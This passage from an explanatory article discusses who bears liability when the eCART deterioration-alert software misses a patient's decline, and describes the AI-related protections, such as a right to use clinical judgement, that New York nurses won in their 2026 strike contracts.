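If no alert came, responsibility depends largely on why. At a threshold of 93, eCART misses about half of deteriorations in normal use. A hospital that knew this and kept its rounds would have a good defence, and so would a nurse who did her rounds properly. The hospital's position would be much worse if it had cancelled the round at which she would have found the patient deteriorating, or if the alerts had been off for a week and nobody had checked. A fault in the code would suggest that the manufacturer was responsible.

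Manufacturers must report harmful events connected with their devices to the FDA, but when software is known to miss half of cases, a single miss may never look like a device failure. FDA clearance also doesn't settle who pays. The agency told AgileMD that it doesn't evaluate contract liability warranties, so a hospital should check whether its purchase contract makes it pay for the supplier's mistakes.

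The fairest approach is probably to hold each party responsible for the decisions it controlled. The nurse answers for her examination of the patient, the hospital for the threshold and the staffing, and the manufacturer for the code and its accuracy claims.

### What New York's nurses won

Some nurses have tried to use their union contracts to secure the right to disagree with software. On 12 January 2026, nurses at three private hospital systems in New York City began the largest and longest nurses' strike in the city's history. HealthDay's *Final Group of Striking Nurses Returns to Work in New York* (2026) puts the number of strikers at about 15,000. AI was one of the issues, along with staffing, pay, health benefits and workplace violence.

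More than 20,000 nurses at 12 private hospitals now have safeguards against AI in their contracts for the first time, according to their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA). Nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai voted on 9 to 11 February to approve their new contracts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses ratify contracts at Montefiore, Mount Sinai as NewYork-Presbyterian strike continues*. Those at NewYork-Presbyterian rejected one offer before accepting a later one on 21 February, with 93% in favour. Some nurses did not have to strike for the safeguards. National Nurses United's *New York City nurses win after largest nurse strike in city history* lists eight hospitals that agreed to protect nursing practice from AI in the days before the strike deadline.

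The most detailed public account of the wording of the AI terms is *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital* (Schreiber, 2026), published by the World Socialist Web Site, which wanted the strike to continue. Schreiber, a critic of the union's leaders, reports that a nurse at NewYork-Presbyterian who disagrees with an AI recommendation may use their own clinical judgement. If AI directly reduces the number of employees, management and the union must "meet and discuss, in good faith" how to avoid this, but the clause doesn't forbid the job losses. HealthDay calls the terms "limits on the use of artificial intelligence", which sounds stronger than what Schreiber describes.

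A written right to use clinical judgement is still worth having. A nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient could cite it if her manager threatened discipline. But Adam Hart's dispute in Nevada was with a charge nurse who relied on the software, and a hospital could argue that a clause about AI recommendations doesn't cover an order from a supervisor. A stronger clause would also cover any protocol an alert triggers, and would prohibit discipline for refusing in good faith.

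Enforcement may also be slow. Schreiber reports that an arbitrator awarded nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian about $400,000 for understaffing, and that the hospital appealed and refused to pay in the meantime. A dispute over an ignored objection to an alert could take just as long, and a patient can't wait for the result. The contract also binds only the hospital and the union. A nurse might use it to show a court that her employer expected her to use her judgement, but it can't stop a patient from suing her if that judgement was wrong.
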